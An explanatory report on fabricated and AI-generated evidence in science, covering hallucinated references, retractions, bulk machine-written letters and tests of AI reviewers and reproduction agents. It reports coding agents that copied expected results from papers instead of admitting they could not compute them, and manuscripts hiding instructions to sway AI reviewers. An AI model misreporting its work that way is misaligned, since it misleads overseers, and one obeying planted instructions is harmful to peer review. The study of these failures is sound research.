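Publishers have different rules on AI-generated images. PLOS allows them if authors report which tool they used, how they used it and how they checked the output, according to Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science*. Cell Reports bans AI-made graphical abstracts, the pictures that summarise a paper, and restricts AI in charts of data. Springer Nature prohibits generated images, with some exceptions. An honest author who moves a paper to another publisher may therefore have to redraw a harmless diagram.

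Editors can enforce these rules only if someone notices the image or the author admits to using AI. The rules do give an editor grounds to reject a paper without proving that its author meant to deceive anyone. But rules about how a picture was made don't address false captions, and an ordinary photograph with a false caption does more damage than a generated drawing with an honest one.

### How much gets through

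Zhao and colleagues measured how many hallucinated references, one kind of synthetic evidence, remain after peer review and editing. They compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references.

The figure covers only preprints that reached publication, so journals get no credit for rejecting manuscripts over their references, although authors may have sent those manuscripts elsewhere. On the other hand, authors may have removed some of the missing 14.7% themselves while revising. The preprints also date from 2025 or earlier, when fewer journals checked references automatically.

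A journal's prestige gives readers limited protection against hallucinated references. These were markedly less common in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and markedly more common in the bottom tenth, but in between the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without falling steadily as impact rose. Some invented works now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so an author who looks one up there may wrongly conclude that it exists.

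A journal could check whether references exist far more easily than whether an experiment took place. If most invented references go undetected, invented results probably do too, unless they show signs of fabrication that a reviewer happens to recognize.

### Correcting published papers

In three samples of retracted papers, from rheumatology, microRNA research and clinical trials, the median delay before retraction ranged from 18 to 22 months. Publishers told STM that they can settle clear cases of plagiarism within weeks, but that cases with disputed facts or a university inquiry can take months or years.

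Springer Nature retracted 1,462 papers in 2025, 57% of which were published before 2024. It retracted another 1,535 in the first half of 2026. The increase may come from a larger integrity team working through old papers as much as from new fraud. STM's June 2026 summary of its report lists only 2,227 retractions by all publishers in 2025. That would mean Springer Nature issued two-thirds of the world's retractions while publishing roughly a tenth of that year's papers, so STM's total probably leaves many out.

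The best evidence on what happens after a complaint comes from research on animals with bleeding around the brain. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a search for promising treatments. The researchers became suspicious when hundreds of compounds appeared to work in animals although doctors had no effective treatment for patients, so they checked the papers' images instead. Of 608 papers, 243 (40%) had problems, nearly all involving reused images.

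From August 2023 they reported the problems on the public forum PubPeer and to the journals or publishers. By the end of July 2025 the 243 papers stood as follows:

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 55 | 22.6% |
| Retracted | 19 | 7.8% |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 2.9% |
| Notice that an investigation was under way | 5 | 2.1% |
| None of these | 157 | 64.6% |

Some of the reports were recent, so journals may act on more of them. But nine of the 55 corrected papers still had problems or turned out to have new ones. Journals rarely used expressions of concern, even though they can issue them before an inquiry ends.

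Researchers also keep using papers after they are retracted. More than a third of the systematic reviews affected by retracted trials were published after a retraction, though some reviewers had probably finished their searches before then. Journals can catch many of these citations by checking each reference list against public records of retractions, as Springer Nature now does.

### The first weeks of a dispute

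A disputed finding is often still a preprint in its first weeks, so journals have not screened it and cannot retract it. Even when a journal has published the claim, an investigation usually takes too long to provide an answer when people most need one.

The Surgisphere case shows that a journal can move faster. The Lancet retracted the hydroxychloroquine paper within two weeks. The company's refusal to share the records was reason enough, so the editors did not have to decide whether anyone had invented them. Other journals could routinely request the original data as soon as a specific, serious objection arrives, set a short deadline, tell readers about the request and publish a warning if the authors refuse.

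Early notices can harm innocent people. STM points out that public accusations can damage authors whom an investigation later clears, and a rival could file complaints just to get a warning attached to a competitor's paper. A neutral notice would limit the harm if it described the question, recorded that the authors had been asked for data and gave a date for the next update.

A journal that already holds a paper's raw files can respond to an objection faster, because it can send them to an independent specialist the same day. This is a strong reason to collect the files at submission, even if nobody has time to examine them all.

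### Machine-written letters

Readers can also challenge a paper through a letter to the editor, and journals usually invite the authors to reply. Letters normally skip peer review, so they can be one of the quickest ways to get criticism into a journal. Since 2023, people appear to have been using AI to produce letters in bulk.

Carlos Chaccour came across the problem after he and Matthew Rudd published a paper on malaria in NEJM. A letter accused them of ignoring a study that supposedly showed mosquitoes become resistant. Chaccour had written that study, and it did not show this, according to an article from McGill University. The letter also misdescribed another of his papers. Its author, a physician who had not published letters before, published 84 on 58 topics in 2025.

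Chaccour, Rudd and others then examined more than 730,000 letters from the previous 20 years. In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues (2025) found a small group of authors whose combined output rose from the bottom 5% in 2005 to 2022 to the top 5% in 2023 to 2025, largely by displacing other authors. According to the commentary *Pandora's Box*, these "prolific debutantes" published in 1,930 journals, with 175 letters in The Lancet and 122 in NEJM. Pandey (2026) notes in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* that the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376%.

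The evidence for AI use is the timing, the implausible range of subjects and the results of text detectors, which, according to Pandey, scored the letters of the physician with 84 as machine-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so this doesn't prove that a machine wrote any particular letter. Chaccour and colleagues say only that the surge "seems attributable" to generative AI. Some people chased publications this way earlier, including one who published more than 500 letters in a year, but the tools have clearly made it easier. In early 2025 Neurosurgical Review retracted 129 letters and commentaries over suspected undeclared AI use and stopped accepting letters for a time.

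A chatbot can write a letter criticizing a paper in seconds, while the paper's authors must check each reference and work out whether the criticism applies. If a careful reply takes a day, replying to ten letters takes two working weeks. The burden is heaviest in contested fields, where critics have many papers to choose from and readers may take silence as an admission. Many machine-written letters also include complaints about wide confidence intervals or small samples, which are common in early studies of a new finding. A reader who already doubts the finding may not notice that the same complaints would apply to almost any study.

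### Must authors answer?

Pandey proposes that journals flag people who publish more than ten letters in their first year of letter-writing and whose letters outnumber their original papers by more than five to one. An editor would then judge whether a flagged writer's letter engages with the full study. Pandey also wants letter-writers to show expertise in the subject and declare that they have read the whole paper. Authors would then have to answer far fewer letters.

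Pandey's main proposal is that journals publish a letter only together with the authors' reply. This protects readers from one-sided criticism, but it could backfire because every published letter would need a reply. Authors could also block a good criticism by never answering it, unless the journal sets a deadline and then publishes the letter alone.

Restricting letters based on who wrote them is risky because outsiders have exposed several of the worst cases. Jack Lawrence was a medical student when he found plagiarism in the ivermectin preprint, and Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, was the first person known to challenge the materials study by the MIT student Aidan Toner-Rodgers. A strict test of expertise might have excluded both. Pandey recognises part of this risk and warns that statisticians and trainees often write many legitimate letters, so a high number of letters from one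 person should only prompt an editor to look more closely.

Limits based on the type of criticism have similar problems. One of the most damaging objections to the Surgisphere paper concerned its confidence intervals, which are also a common subject of automated letters. Unlike those letters, the Surgisphere critics showed how many deaths the intervals would have required. Morley (2025), writing for the editors of the journal PRiMER, likewise calls legitimate criticism vital but urges editors to watch for letters produced only to fill CVs. Authors with something to hide could also dismiss any awkward letter as machine-written, and a text detector could rarely settle the matter.

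A fairer rule would depend on the letter's content. Editors could ask writers to identify the number, figure or passage they dispute and explain what is wrong with it, then forward only letters that do so. This would let through a sound objection found with AI. It would have stopped the malaria letter, which misdescribed the real papers it cited, only if the editor had read those papers. Small journals have little time for that. Pandey's journal, the World Journal of Surgical Oncology, has to manually link letters to the papers they criticise because its submission software can't.

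## Can AI reviewers catch fabricated evidence?

Editors rarely have time to check every claim in a manuscript, so some conferences and journals now use AI reviewers, which are language models that assess manuscripts alone or alongside people. An AI reviewer can judge a paper from its text or search it for errors. If the authors share their data and code, it can also rerun their analysis. Recent models do all of this fairly well on genuine research. Fabricated research is harder to assess, because a carefully invented experiment may contain no errors.

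### Judging a paper from its text

Most of the large trials come from computer science, where conferences review full papers much as journals do elsewhere. In autumn 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had a language model comment on the reviews that people had written, not on the papers. The organisers chose more than 20,000 reviews at random to receive comments, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 27% of the reviewers who got comments revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised reviews more informative.

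A year later the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went further and gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system finished in under 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. But about half of the committee members thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% thought it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews.

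In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the groups differed less than the organisers intended. Neither policy let reviewers hand over the assessment itself to AI, so the experiment did not test AI judgement.

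The most careful comparison of AI and human reviewers outside computer science is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, were correct, important and supported. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human reviewers. The models' recurring weaknesses included a poor grasp of conventions in small subfields and excessive criticism of minor issues.

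The comparison probably favours the models a little. The researchers limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, and a reviewer who lists only the strongest points will usually score better. All 82 papers had passed review at respected journals and were presumably genuine, so the study can't show how the models would treat a fake paper.

AI reviewers also seem able to tell good papers from weak ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning papers that had done well, for example in citations or review scores, with papers that had done badly. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. Human verdicts are an inconsistent standard, though. When two committees at NeurIPS, another leading conference, independently reviewed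 the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

Papers fabricated to look good could score well with AI reviewers. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues report that AI reviewers running on 2025 models accepted many fabricated papers, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

### How many human reviews did AI write?

AI already writes many supposedly human reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that AI wrote 15,899 of them in full and had some part in more than half. As a check, the company ran its software on reviews for the 2022 conference, and it flagged none as fully AI-generated.

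At ICML 2026 the same company's software classed only 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban on AI, and 37.0% under the looser policy. The first figure seems low, since only 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking the ban. Some may not have admitted it, and the survey's 1,486 respondents may have been more careful than other reviewers. Detectors also often mistake human-written reviews for AI text when the reviewer has polished them with AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 of those reviewers' own submissions as a penalty.

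A fabricated paper could therefore reach publication with less human scrutiny than readers assume. Emi also found that scores were higher in reviews to which AI had contributed more, though reviewers who use AI more may also differ in other ways. Some manuscripts have contained hidden instructions meant to win a favourable AI review. ICLR treats these as collusion if they succeed.

### Searching a paper for errors

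Researchers usually test error detection by planting known mistakes in sound papers and counting how many a model reports.

| Published | Test | Best system | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Xi and colleagues | 713 errors that undermine a paper's main claims, in machine-learning papers | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
| April 2026, Biswas and colleagues | 783 errors in AI papers | The AAAI system | 63.9% |
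| June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in papers from eight fields, including economics and genomics | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| November 2026, Litvak | 100 errors in ten psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

Better models probably explain part of the rise from 39% to about 71%, but the tests also differ. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) required a model to locate the error among its ten most likely candidates, a stricter standard than mentioning the problem somewhere in a long review. System design matters too. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when they simply asked it to review each paper, and 71.6% when OpenAIReview took it through the paper a passage at a time.

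Human reviewers may do worse than AI reviewers. In an older experiment described by Kim, Deng and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified a planted flaw. But researchers often tell a model to find errors, while busy reviewers with several papers to read aren't necessarily looking for them.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) also tried combining systems. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors by itself, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. This matters for detecting fabricated research, where the best clue may be an omission, such as a missing trial registration or hospital name. Giving the model a checklist of what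 every paper must include might help, though Litvak did not test this.

Several models may provide fewer independent opinions than they seem to. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Litvak found that different models still catch different errors, but a panel of models may share blind spots that a panel of people would not.

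The tests above mostly measure how many errors a system finds, not how many false alarms it raises. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Nobody checked the remaining comments, though some were probably right, since the original papers also had flaws. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained most about false alarms and trivial points.

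In *Tampered ML*, published in October, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. The researchers took 1,858 experiment designs from machine-learning papers and changed a detail in each, typically about 2% of the text, so that the experiment no longer supported its claim. Models saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the versions in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

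Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the items and scored 79.6% on the rest. Both models' true abilities may be higher, because the researchers had removed questions that other models found easy, and human checkers judged only about 86% of the items valid. The mistakes are still worrying because models sometimes preferred the flawed design for looking more specific, more open about its methods or closer to common practice, and a fabricated paper can easily have all of these qualities.

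### Why the text can't show that an experiment took place

Reviewers, whether human or AI, can catch fabricated evidence only when the forger makes a mistake or when something outside the paper contradicts it. If one laboratory runs an experiment and another invents the same results and produces an identical paper, a reviewer who sees only the two papers has no basis for treating them differently. A more capable model would not remove this problem.

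Planted errors are an imperfect stand-in for fraud. Changing one sentence in a sound paper usually creates a conflict with the rest of it or leaves a gap in the method, whereas someone who invents a whole study can make the sample size, table and conclusion agree from the start. Statistical checks also depend on the forger making mistakes.

Checking data against outside facts is a better way to catch fabrications that are internally consistent. An AI reviewer that could search the web might have found within minutes the official death counts that contradicted Surgisphere's hydroxychloroquine data. None of the tests above measured how well AI reviewers can do this with fabricated data. The AAAI system had web search, but its designers told it to use published research to judge a paper's significance.

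Real cases of fraud are hard to use for testing. *THEMIS* (2026) describes a set of tests for detecting fraud in scientific papers. Of the 1,432 retracted papers collected for it, only 41 clearly matched its types of fraud. Much of the rest of the test consists of genuine papers with artificial alterations. A system could do well on these and still miss the kind of fake that has never led to a retraction.

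### Rerunning the analysis

A checker who has the authors' data can examine more than the paper's text. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning the authors' own code, repeating the analysis from the paper's description without that code, and testing whether the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis. All three use the original data, whereas a replication collects new data.

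In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested AI agents, which are models that can run programs and fix problems without help. They made 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced every tested result for 78.0% of the papers. For OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%.

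The difference came partly from practical obstacles such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Claude Code got past all of them, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. In 2024, the best agent scored only 19% on the hardest tasks in an earlier test that also covered medicine and computer science. That test used different papers, but the improvement is large enough that routine computational checks now look feasible.

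Alizadeh and colleagues chose results they could reproduce themselves, so these rates do not measure how reliable social science is. The rates also do not apply to the many papers whose authors share nothing.

The agents were less independent when they could see the paper. The test included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. With only the files, Claude Code and Codex correctly reported this every time. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a journal could easily avoid the problem by withholding the paper until the agent has finished its calculations. The team also found that subtle changes in wording could push agents to search for an analysis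 that confirmed the published result.

An AI agent would probably have helped with the ivermectin preprint from Egypt, whose death counts did not match its own data file. Rerunning the analysis would have revealed the mismatch within minutes of opening the file. But it would not expose an invented dataset whose totals match the paper, because correct code gives the same answer whether or not the patients are real.

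### What it costs to make a claim and to check it

Generative AI has made almost every kind of scientific claim cheaper to produce, but it has not made every kind cheaper to check.

| Claim | How someone can check it | Cost of checking | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited paper exists | Search databases for it | Seconds, plus a person's time for each mismatch | Whether the paper supports the claim |
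| A mathematical proof is correct | Run a formal version through a proof checker | Little, once a formal version exists | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| The code gives the reported result | Have an agent rerun it on the data | Little, if the authors share everything | Whether the data are real |
| The paper is free of errors | Have an AI reviewer read it | From under $1 to about $50 | Whether the experiment took place |
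| A laboratory effect is real | Repeat the experiment | Weeks to years of work | Why the results differ, if they do |

Even checking references takes some human work. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers from six computational-linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Their software compared cited titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, cited at least one work that doesn't exist. All 295 had passed human review.

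Only one flagged paper in ten was a true case. The software had usually flagged the others because it misread a reference or failed to find a real one. But of the 77 papers with four or more doubtful references, 59 were true cases, so a conference could save a lot of work by starting with those. Badalova and Mayr found similar problems in the checking tools they tested.

Checking can keep pace with new claims more easily when they contain everything needed to test them, as mathematical proofs do. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can confirm every step. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean version of the proof the next day. OpenAI published both versions later that month, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*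 (2026). Mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but they do need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

A reviewer cannot verify an experiment from the paper alone, because the evidence is in the laboratory. Replications in the cancer project took an average of 197 weeks. If a forger posted one fake cancer paper a week, and each took that long to replicate, keeping up would require 197 teams working at once. Nobody would replicate them all, so most would go unchallenged, or researchers would learn to ignore new results from unfamiliar laboratories, including honest ones.

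AI reviewers are cheap to run, but people have to assess their comments. Scancar and colleagues screened about 2.6 million cancer papers for signs of paper mills using only titles and abstracts. At Litvak's price of $0.30 per paper, GPT-5.5 could read the full texts for roughly $800,000. If it made 51 comments on each paper, as it did on the psychology papers, people would have about 135 million comments to assess. At one minute each, this would take more than 1,000 working years. With a narrower instruction, such as to report only impossible numbers, it would make far fewer comments but miss more problems.

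Nguyen and colleagues theorize that if checking falls too far behind, overloaded reviewers become less accurate and acceptance becomes more random. Researchers then have more reason to submit weak papers, which overloads reviewers further. In this theory, only getting better at telling good papers from bad ones can stop the spiral, and AI reviewers might help do that. But the theory is about weak papers, and AI reviewers would help less with polished fakes, which could look like good papers to them.

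### Will AI expose most fraud or mainly help forgers?

*How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, 2026), by Leonid Schneider, a journalist who covers research misconduct, describes how forgers and investigators can use much the same technology. Chemists faking a spectrum, a graph that helps identify a substance, used to spend hours piecing it together from parts of other spectra. AI can now generate convincing data from nothing, including raw data, but it can also be trained to find tiny duplications in old spectra. Schneider asks whether the paper mills or the people investigating them will win.

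The argument that AI will expose fabricated evidence is strongest for old papers. A forger who copied part of a graph in 2012 can't go back and remove the copy, and each new tool may find it. Software can search millions of published papers for reused images, impossible averages and conflicting numbers with far less labor than a manual search would take. This may also deter forgers now, since tools built in the next decade could expose a fake that today's tools miss.

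There isn't enough evidence to claim that AI will expose most fraud. No one knows how much fraud there is, and many old papers give only averages and selected pictures, so careful fabrication in them may be impossible to detect. Patient-level records helped Carlisle find many false trials, but researchers may have lost the records behind old papers, or may say that they have. Even when someone finds a problem, journals may not act on it. They took no visible action on most of the papers that Aquarius and colleagues reported.

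Forgers have several advantages with new papers. They can use the public checking tools too, and AI-generated data need not contain anything copied. Taloni and colleagues found that invented datasets can also pass most statistical tests. Litvak expects AI-generated research to grow faster than people's ability to evaluate it, even though AI reviewers are getting better.

Both views could be right about different papers. AI will probably reveal many old fakes made by copying, while new fakes become harder to detect from the paper alone. In a live dispute, exposing a fake ten years later does little to help a doctor or laboratory that has to decide this month.

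Researchers could test part of this disagreement now. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) describes a collection of 800 papers that journals retracted for fraud, each paired with a genuine paper from the same journal and year. Its creators built it to compare the wording of the two groups, but it would also work for testing AI reviewers. Researchers would have to keep the retraction notices from the models and allow for the chance that the models had seen them in training. The test would still cover only fraud that somebody had already caught.
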